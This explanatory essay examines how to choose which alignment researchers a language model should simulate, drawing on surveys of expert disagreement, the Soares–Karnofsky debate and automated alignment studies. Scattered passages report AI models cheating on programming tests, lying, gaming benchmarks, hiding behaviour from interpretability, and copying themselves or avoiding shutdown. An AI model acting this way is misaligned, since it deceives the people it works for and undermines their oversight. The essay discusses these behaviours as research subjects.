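# Choosing Which Alignment Researchers to Simulate When Experts Disagree

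## What does it mean to simulate an alignment researcher, and why must someone choose?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Part of it looks like ordinary science. Researchers train a model, measure what it does, change something and measure again. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes this empirical work from conceptual work, where people check arguments mainly by thinking about them. Both kinds depend on a limited number of people working at human speed, so several writers have proposed handing the work to a language model that reproduces the reasoning of existing researchers.

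A language model is a program that generates text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents to predict what comes next in each one. To predict well, the model needs a good deal of information about people. For instance, to continue an argument on a web forum, it needs some representation of each participant's goals, temperament and style. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters that a model learns to reproduce personas, and give Barack Obama as an example. The proposal is to simulate alignment researchers in the same way. If a model can continue a speech by Obama, perhaps it can also continue a paper by a particular researcher, or produce one that the researcher has not yet written.

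A simulated researcher is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to produce what a particular real researcher would write or conclude. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the simulation and uses its output. The selector is whoever decides which researchers to simulate. The operator and selector will often be the same, but an outside board could, for example, pick the researchers for a simulation that a company runs.

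### Uploads, fine-tuning and prompts

Ideally, the simulation would be a mind upload, a working copy of a researcher's mind running on a computer, but nobody can make one. Enthusiasts imagine uploading productive research groups, with their consent, running thousands of copies at many times human speed, and solving alignment within years or even months.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, is the cheaper substitute. One online recipe for a "mini-MIRI in your pocket", named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, is to collect everything a person has written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat when a better model comes out. The user can then ask the replica to find ways around a set of containment measures, or to explain how a "surprisingly simple solution to alignment"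 would go wrong. A reader of the recipe proposed testing the replica by asking it and the real researcher the same questions, comparing the answers, and letting the researcher rate the replica. The simulation's fidelity is how closely the two sets of answers match.

The easiest way to simulate a researcher is with a prompt, the text an operator gives the model to continue or answer. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a named or described person. A prompt can also describe a situation without specifying who the researchers are. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* outlines a way to get research from a world in which everyone cooperates on alignment. The operator writes fake press statements, news articles and research publications from that world, and finishes with the title of a paper reviewing ten years of its research, which the model then writes.

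Prompting and fine-tuning overlap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats both as ways of giving a model evidence about which text to produce. A prompt has limited room, so an operator who wants to convey a researcher's collected works may do better to fine-tune the model on them.

These ideas took shape when language models were cruder to use than they are now. In early 2022, according to *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a user typically typed a passage and the model completed it, with no other apparent aim. Janus, the pseudonymous writer the essay discusses, argued in September 2022 that such systems are best understood as simulators. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credits Janus with the strategy of using them for alignment research, and describes a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a very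 powerful model would simulate a world containing a superhuman alignment researcher. In the weak version, operators could fine-tune a less powerful model on alignment writing and ask it to criticize a proposal or turn a rough draft into a full post. They could still have it simulate a researcher and hope some of its ideas were useful.

### Simulating a researcher and predicting what the researcher will publish

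Prompting a language model to write as a researcher is a different task from running an upload of that researcher, not just a lower-quality version of it. John Wentworth, who posts on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth, explains the difference using himself as the example. Suppose an operator asks a model for a johnswentworth post from 2050. The operator wants what a simulated copy of Wentworth would write after decades of undisturbed work in a stable, research-friendly environment. But a text predictor estimates what text would appear under his name in 2050, given where the world is actually heading. If the world is heading for a takeover by a hostile AI before then, the best prediction is something that AI wrote under Wentworth's name, presumably to influence readers.

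He argues that no wording of the prompt can fully fix this, because a prompt only narrows down the texts that might exist in the world the model has learned about. The quiet research environment belongs to a different world. Reaching it would require changing the model's internals, which researchers could do only in a basic way when he wrote.

He still ranks human mimicry as the best of what he calls the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He argues that simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have, and may do better because they can run faster than real time. He also argues that their aims will be as good as those of the people they copy, though he acknowledges that this assumes training produces a model that imitates people and has no hidden objective.

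He mainly worries that mimicry can improve humanity's odds only by a limited factor, and that it grows more dangerous as operators ask for work further from what people have already written. For example, asking for a post from 2025 was safer than asking for one from 2050. But he thinks prompting for near-future alignment research is "absolutely what you should do" if a model with human-level intelligence is about to arrive and nobody can delay its release.

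The claim that a simulation does no worse than the researchers depends on which researchers are simulated. In the field as a whole, researchers check and contradict one another. An operator who simulates only one of them gets, at best, something no worse than that person working without the others. If that person has spent years on a mistaken approach, a faithful copy will pursue the same approach faster. The claim holds for the whole field only if the simulated group resembles the field in the ways that matter, and someone has to judge which ways those are.

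### Conditioning a predictor on human authors

Hubinger and colleagues worked out the prompting version in detail. They treat a language model as predicting what a camera will record. The "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the world into the training data. Conditioning the model means supplying an observation and asking what else the camera would record if that observation were real. Their basic proposal is to choose observations that lead the model to predict the most useful possible human writing, and their main example is alignment research.

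Operators have to make sure the model simulates a human author, because it may otherwise simulate an AI. The paper uses chess as an example: an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by humans in 1990, but by a machine in 2022. The same could become true of alignment papers, and the AI most likely to have written a brilliant one might be hostile. The paper also cautions against feeding one simulation's results into the next, because a year of research appearing overnight is hard to explain by human effort. It favors many separate runs, each with a modest request.

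They also tried two prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned with human feedback. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model produced a text that began by saying that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model produced an introduction saying that the report contained a full solution. They used the first text from each prompt rather than picking flattering samples, but two samples are very few, and claiming a solution in an introduction is far from having one. They also could not tell whether the second text was the model's best effort. The example does illustrate that adding an organisation's name to a prompt can change what kind of document the model produces.

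It also shows a limit on how an operator can choose a researcher. The operator can condition only on things that could show up in the data, such as a name on a title page or signed endorsements from well-known researchers. Whether the paper's claims are true isn't one of those things, so an operator can ask for a paper by ARC or by someone everyone calls brilliant, but not for one by whichever researcher is right.

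### Today's assistants are not plain predictors

Most of this writing is about models that only predict text. The assistants people use in 2026 have also gone through post-training, in which developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and thoughtful. According to Marks and colleagues, users of such a system mostly interact with one default character, the Assistant. A persona prompt may therefore produce the Assistant's impression of a researcher, which could differ from what a model that only predicts text would have produced from the same researcher's writing.

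How much this matters depends on how far post-training moves a model away from prediction. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, with a particular condition built in. Three years later, Marks and colleagues found the general idea that fine-tuning is a form of conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their experiments, a user said a coin flip would decide the model's task. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model then had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same lean towards the preferred task appeared across many variants of the test, while the underlying pre-trained model typically stayed near 50%.

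A predictor has no reason to favour either side of a coin flip, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text that wasn't supposed to be the Assistant's. The experiment involved no alignment researchers, so extending it to research opinions is an analogy, but it gives some reason to suspect that a simulated researcher's verdict on, say, the developer's own safety methods could lean towards the Assistant's. However, in the same paper, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as if the line came from a programming file, much as a pre-trained model would. The model therefore still acts as a predictor to some degree, and an operator with access to the pre-trained version is closer to the situation that the earlier proposals assumed.

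### Leaving out the name does not avoid the choice

An operator who would rather not pick a favourite might ask for an expert without naming one. The recipe for a pocket MIRI includes a prompt like this, meant as a quick first version before any fine-tuning. It tells the model to imagine being "the world's top expert in AI alignment research", then describes that expert. The expert agrees that artificial general intelligence is possible and will eventually be far smarter than people, and thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right that misaligned AI threatens the whole world. The expert also considers it very likely that the first AI able to improve itself recursively will emerge before 2030, has a background in security, and knows a list of research topics, including a rather specialised MIRI project in formal logic.

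This prompt selects a narrow range of experts. It excludes researchers who expect slower progress or who think Yudkowsky overstates the danger. It ends with a request for a summary and evaluation of DeepMind's research on learning from human feedback, "with the focus on how it could go wrong", which partly determines the answer. Dictating an expert's conclusions in the prompt can be a form of cherry-picking.

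If the operator deletes the description and keeps the opening line, the model must still produce one text, with one set of assumptions about how hard alignment is and what is worth trying. Hubinger and colleagues note that when a condition leaves something out, a predictive model should fill the gap with whatever is most plausible. Who most plausibly counts as the world's top expert will depend on who wrote a lot and whom others praised in the training data, and in a post-trained assistant, on the developer's training as well. Fame and volume of writing may correlate with being right about alignment, but nobody in this process has checked. The people who assembled the data and trained the model have in effect chosen the researcher, probably without thinking about it.

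The same gap appears wherever proposals become specific. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests asking for a paper whose solution "persons X, Y, and Z" have approved with high confidence, and an operator has to replace the letters with names. johnswentworth remarks that if he turns into an old researcher who repeats himself for decades, people should prompt for someone else, and he recommends Thane Ruthenis, whose recent writing he likes. He is half joking, but he is still choosing a researcher based on his opinion of that person's posts. Fine-tuning on the whole field does not help much either, because someone has to decide which writings belong to the field, and unless they reweight those writings, the most prolific authors have the most influence. Someone also has to choose the members of a panel, meaning a set of simulated researchers who all get the same question.

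An operator could also ask the model which researcher to simulate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar idea, asking a predictive model what to condition it on, and think this is a better starting point than asking directly for a solution to alignment. They add that the operator still needs some reason to believe that the answer predicts a human and not an AI. Even then, the answer wouldn't settle which researcher to simulate, because it would be one human's advice about which colleagues to trust, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

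## How far do alignment researchers disagree, and does discussion bring them together?

Alignment researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, which methods can solve it and what deserves effort first. Researchers who agree on one of these can still disagree on the others. Two researchers may both consider alignment extremely hard, but one may study the inner workings of models while the other campaigns for a ban on building them. An operator who simulates a researcher gets that person's position on all three questions.

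### How hard is the problem?

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, is a prominent optimist. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He was already optimistic in 2022, but nobody knew then whether models would stay aligned after a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. Some researchers had warned that it could lead models to pursue goals of their own and deceive people in the process. Early models trained with a lot of it did give cause for concern. Leike mentions Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3, which often lied. He still thinks that developments since 2022 favour optimism.

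Evan Hubinger, who led the work on conditioning predictors, is also at Anthropic and discussed his views with Leike before publishing *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but believes the hard part is still ahead. Leike partly agrees. He doesn't claim that anyone has solved alignment, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article about this dispute, quotes him saying that people have to keep doing the work.

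Nate Soares of MIRI holds views much further from Leike's. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Soares is about 85% confident in an argument that training an AI to do important alignment research would, by default, make it dangerous. He says his overall pessimism doesn't rest on this argument, because he sees many separate ways for things to go wrong.

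Simulated researchers with these views would have different priorities. A faithful copy of Leike would probably work on the next generation of models, which he has described as a much easier target than superintelligence. A copy of Hubinger would probably spend more time looking for failures that appear only in models more capable than today's. A copy of Soares might well advise the operator to stop the project, or to find a way to avoid the danger first.

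A February 2026 survey gives some idea of how widely opinions vary. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more. Not all of the attendees were alignment researchers, and critics complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought.

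Some of the spread in answers comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment significantly likely, and wasn't sure disempowerment would be bad. The answers also depend on how hard people expect the world to try to reduce the risk. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks international coordination and serious investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Two researchers could therefore agree on the technical problem but give very different numbers because one trusts governments more.

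### Which methods can work?

Leike wants to automate much of alignment research, and one of his main reasons is that he thinks evaluation is easier than generation. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this holds for many tasks, including alignment research. If people can recognise good research more easily than they can produce it, they can let an AI produce it and check the results. A simulated Leike would probably build better tools for checking research and hand more of the work to models.

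Soares doubts that the field recognises good work so reliably. In his exchange with Karnofsky, he said that many people have placed their hopes in alignment work that he considers obviously hopeless. A simulated Soares would probably reject much of the research that a simulated Leike approved. Leike could still be right that evaluating research is easier than producing it, even if both are hard. But if experts can disagree about whether the same paper is progress or a dead end, a few careful readers won't be enough to check the output of thousands of simulated researchers.

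Attendees of the 2026 summit had a similar argument in the memos they wrote for one another. Some treated automated alignment research as a viable strategy, while others asked whether it differed at all from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. The sceptics would presumably raise the same objection to simulating researchers.

Having AI solve alignment wasn't a favourite idea among alignment researchers two years earlier either. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, most of whom responded to a post on the web forum LessWrong. They were most excited about evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do, and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They were less excited about having AI solve the problem, and least excited about theoretical approaches. An operator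 who picked one of them at random to simulate would therefore have a good chance of getting someone who prefers other plans to the operator's own.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust interpretability. In 2026 CaML, a group that works on making AI systems compassionate, polled a panel of 14 researchers and a wider online community. In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was almost evenly split, but it is a poor sample of the field because, by one reader's count, about five of the 14 mainly study animal welfare or digital minds. One panellist thought hiding would happen only under strong training pressure or if the AI had a great deal of influence over training, while another expected something like an evolutionary arms race. These two views lead to different research. Someone who holds the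 first could rely on interpretability and take care not to train against it, while someone who holds the second would want other safeguards.

### What deserves effort first?

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate research areas from a list of 105. Each expert scored an area's importance (how much solving it would reduce the risk of severe harm) and its tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. Six of the top ten involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and monitoring AI agents also scored highly. The paper recommends that funders start with evaluations, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments in which several AIs interact.

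Berg and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the popularity of evaluations and interpretability. They suspect that researchers like this work because it offers tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term, and that the field has settled for good approaches when better ones exist. They want more people to try neglected approaches. Their company pursues such approaches, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their respondents also tended to think that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well.

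A simulated researcher who shared the majority view in O'Brien and colleagues' survey might design tests for AI agents, while a simulated Berg would look for ideas that hardly anyone has tried. The survey isn't enough to choose between them, because only three or four people rated most of the top areas, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year, $10 million limit works against slower and more expensive research. For example, respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) as important but not tractable within that limit. An operator with thousands of fast simulated researchers would face very different limits, so the experts' ranking might not apply.

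Expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive also affect priorities. AGI here means AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The organisers of the 2026 summit asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 respondents favoured more work on the risk of humans using AI to take power. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research as one of up to three fields that most needed significantly more money and people. On takeover by misaligned AI, respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer resources on average, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. A simulation of someone who expects AGI in 2040 might therefore recommend putting fewer resources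 into the problem that the operator built it to solve.

An operator can't reliably learn how researchers differ by asking one simulated researcher what the others think. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers predicted well which research directions their peers would favour, but wrongly thought that most of their peers expected AGI within five years.

### Soares and Karnofsky on training an AI to do alignment research

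The argument between Soares and Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began in late 2022, when Soares told him that his essays on AI risk had left out a key difficulty. They discussed it on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote a summary that Soares reviewed in full. The case they settled on involves training a model to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher.

They agreed on a good deal. Both thought an AI would be dangerous if it was powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursued what they call convergent instrumental subgoals, and didn't reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding being turned off. They also agreed that rewarding AIs for ever more impressive results would tend to make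 them dangerous, because the AIs would learn to avoid bad actions only when their overseers could catch them.

Karnofsky therefore proposed a gentler kind of training. In his scenario, developers build a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, and predicting text makes it capable enough to fill in for today's top alignment researchers. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to get it to act exactly as one researcher would, even on questions unlike any in its training. Both men accept that a fully faithful imitation would be safe, because the researcher wants resources and options to some degree but doesn't commit atrocities. They disagree about whether this training would produce such an imitation.

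Soares thinks important research depends on pursuing instrumental subgoals. Karnofsky illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who is working out what each neuron in a neural network does. At first, a model can predict her next step from simple habits, such as moving on to another neuron when she finishes one. Those habits stop helping once she has decoded them all, because she then steps back, asks what she is trying to achieve, identifies the obstacles and changes her plan. A model that can't do these things might decode the first neuron again, which would be harmless but useless. A model that can do them might continue her research, but it has also learned to reconsider its goals and remove obstacles to them. Soares expects it to keep doing this until it ends up with strange goals.

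He also thinks that learning to reliably avoid terrible actions takes a lot more training than learning to pursue subgoals. People gain resources and overcome obstacles in all kinds of writing, so the model trains on many examples of this, but on far fewer of people behaving well in extreme situations, such as having the power to conquer the world. Even Alice's good behaviour could mislead it. She doesn't murder strangers for research money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because it would be a bad way to get paperclips. Finally, an AI that pursues resources badly can notice that it isn't getting any and correct itself, but nothing similar would correct a mistake about which actions are off limits.

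Soares's argument needs both premises, and Karnofsky doubts each. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to prevent egregious actions, which is a less demanding goal than teaching an AI everything humans value. He also thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not particularly reflective. This second doubt may matter more, because if he accepted Soares's view of research, he would expect the AI to end up much further from its training data and would find it less plausible that the AI would still behave safely there.

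*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. In those terms, Soares and Karnofsky disagree mainly about causes. They mean the same thing by "dangerous AI" and both want to avoid it, but they expect the same training to have different effects.

Neither Soares nor Karnofsky could show that the other was wrong. Soares said his confidence came from a game he plays in his head. He imagines a way the AI could go wrong after training, an opponent answers that the training data would have corrected it, and they go back and forth until one of them has to rely on something far-fetched. He admitted that players would find it hard to agree on whose argument was more far-fetched, and thought that he and Karnofsky each expected to win. Karnofsky accepted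 that Soares had almost certainly spent more time on the question, but still didn't defer to him. He had discussed related topics with several machine learning researchers, and thought they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he had very little confidence in that judgement.

Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI, without dramatic changes in training methods, became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper while remaining silly and unreflective in other ways. He would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because they disagree about which alignment research is any good. Karnofsky acknowledged that if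 he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think that events had supported his own view, or at least hadn't counted against it.

A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case, but questioned whether a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, given how much it had improved OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. That matters because Karnofsky's case for safety relies on the model mostly imitating a person. The reviewer also argued that even an accurate simulation of a human could be dangerous, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. If so, whoever chooses which researchers to simulate has to consider their character as well as the quality of their ideas.

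### Eight weeks of structured discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, tried a more systematic approach in April and May 2023 by organising an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, as they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community recommended the domain experts in the concerned group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, and the other two were domain experts. The project therefore mostly compared AI experts with skilled outsiders, so its findings apply to disputes among alignment researchers only by analogy.

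Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Discussion may not have caused even that much change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The forecasts aren't comparable with the 2026 summit's, because an existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and didn't include disempowerment as such.

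The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

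Even a good question may not be very informative. A concerned participant might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event happening by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they should if her forecasts are consistent. By Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, learning whether the event happened would be only about 5–10% as informative as learning from an oracle whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

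The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence that it didn't come from a lack of engagement or from misunderstanding, because both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement, while those about the longer term explained more. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar odds, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years.

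The two groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned participants were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous capabilities in real systems.

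An earlier tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One explanation they suggest is that people look for evidence that supports their existing views, especially when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this, strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future.

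### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Philosophers call a disagreement deep when people also disagree about what counts as evidence or good reasoning, so shared facts don't settle it. Not all disagreement about AI is deep. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Soares's worry about subgoals, and the least concerned tended to know the least about such ideas. Some of them might change their minds if they learned more, although people who doubt the risk also have less reason to read about it.

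Soares and Karnofsky both understand the idea well, so learning more about it won't resolve their dispute. They disagree partly about evidence. Soares gains confidence from playing through imagined training runs, while Karnofsky gives more weight to his own sense of how creative work happens and to other researchers' reactions. They also expect to disagree about whether future research papers show real progress. Similarly, one of the two groups of forecasters considered theoretical arguments a reason to worry, while the other doubted that they were much use for predicting the future.

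Still, both groups of forecasters said that tests for dangerous capabilities would affect their views. In their discussion, Soares described a way for alignment to be very hard that Karnofsky found plausible and hadn't considered before. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed some minds too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition was right. Soares and Karnofsky had no such study because they were arguing about a hypothetical training process.

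Running simulated versions of them at high speed wouldn't by itself provide that evidence. It might help if they mainly needed more time to think, and Karnofsky said that someone who thought in much more detail might reasonably become about 70% confident in Soares's view. But faithful copies would also reproduce their different ideas about what counts as evidence. If a simulated Soares and a simulated Karnofsky quickly agreed, the operator would have to check whether they had found a better argument or the model had stopped imitating one of them properly.

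## When does it matter which researcher is simulated?

Choosing between a simulated Leike and a simulated Soares affects the result only when the operator can't measure which output is better, the two researchers would answer differently, and the model reproduces that difference. If the operator can measure which answer is better, they can simulate both researchers, or neither, and keep whatever scores best. If both researchers would give the same answer, either simulation will do. And if the model answers in much the same way under either name, its default opinions will determine the result.

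### Questions that a measurement can settle

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do alignment research without imitating anyone in particular. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten alignment failures in smaller models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so the model won't refuse it).

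Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method, and used it to train the smaller model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Each score was the fraction of the possible improvement over the untrained model that the method achieved. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. To check that the methods worked more generally, Chen and colleagues also tested them on a benchmark the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.

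Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers as a human baseline. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. And researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time, resources and incentives.

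Another comparison in the same study is more relevant to choosing researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then improve it or drop it for something better. Both kinds of run performed about equally well. This suggests that when agents can measure their progress, it matters little whose idea they start from. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents read the same literature beforehand. The experiment didn't simulate named researchers, but a simulated Leike and a simulated Soares with the same benchmarks and 150 attempts might well end up with methods of similar quality.

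Researchers' judgement still matters because someone has to choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the benchmarks. This choice affects the results, since agents' improvements didn't generalise when they optimised for a single benchmark. Hubinger, for example, could accept every score in the experiment and still doubt that the benchmarks cover the failures he worries about. Agents can also game a benchmark. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

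Many alignment questions have no such score. Chen and colleagues mention scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge for themselves, and eliciting latent knowledge. Nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that hasn't been discovered. There is also no score for Soares and Karnofsky's question of whether training an AI to do alignment research makes it dangerous, or for the question of whether to build a more capable model at all. People may eventually observe some of the answers, but perhaps only by building the system they were worried about. Until then, an operator who asks a simulated researcher is relying on that researcher's judgement.

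### Questions on which the researchers agree

Even without a score, the operator doesn't have to choose a researcher for many questions, because the candidates would give the same answer. Most competent researchers would find the same bug in a training script. Soares and Karnofsky agreed about what makes an AI dangerous, then disagreed about whether a particular kind of training would produce one. Researchers can also hold different beliefs and recommend the same action, so the operator only has to choose when their recommendations differ. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% could both want a company to test its next model for dangerous capabilities.

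The choice of researcher is more likely to matter in a long project, because each result leads to a decision about what to do next. Two researchers might decode every neuron in a network in the same way, like Karnofsky's imaginary Alice, and then disagree about the next step. If two people would make the same decision 95% of the time, and each decision is independent of the others, they have only about a 36% chance of agreeing on all of 20 decisions. They may still reach the same result by different routes, but an operator can't assume this just because they agree about the first step.

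Before running any simulations, the operator can ask the two real researchers some of the questions and see where their answers differ. If the answers rarely differ, there is little point in arguing at length about whom to simulate. If they often differ, the operator has to find out whether the model can tell the two researchers apart.

### Changing the persona and changing the model

Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on tutoring. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled 825 tutor remarks by purpose, such as giving a hint or building rapport. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then labelled the same remarks as the first expert, as the second expert, and with no persona. The researchers drew the personas from the experts' PhD theses.

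They compared the resulting sets of labels using Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two people each label half of the remarks as hints and half as praise, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Correcting for chance is useful because two people who both label nearly every remark as praise will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the remarks.

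Agreement between labels (κ) ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 when a single model labelled the remarks under different persona conditions, and from about 0.48 to 0.64 when different models labelled them as the same expert. Changing the model therefore changed the labels more than changing the expert did. For this task, choosing the model deserved more effort than choosing between the two experts.

The personas also disagreed much less than the people did. The real experts initially gave different labels to 336 of the 825 remarks, or 41%. GPT-4o, answering as each expert in turn, gave different labels to 110, or 13%. He and colleagues scored the models against the labels the experts eventually agreed on, not against each expert's first label, so these figures don't show whether the personas disagreed about the same remarks as the experts. In another test, two copies of GPT-4o received the experts'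 original labels for the 336 disputed remarks and debated which was right. They reached the experts' eventual decision 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without.

The models were doing annotation, not research. They chose one label for a short remark, and a PhD thesis may contain little about how its author would label it. Leike and Soares have publicly discussed many of the questions an operator would ask, so a model might tell them apart much better. But the operator wants to know what a researcher would say about a new problem, and that person's published conclusions may not be enough to work that out.

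Models also seem to understate disagreement in other fields. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to simulate six real security professionals answering a survey about AI in their work. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones and leaned towards the middle. The sample was tiny. The prompts also described the professionals' jobs and backgrounds but included nothing they had written, so a simulation of a well-documented researcher could do better. If it doesn't, a panel of researchers simulated by one model could appear to agree more than the real researchers do, and its members could share the model's mistakes.

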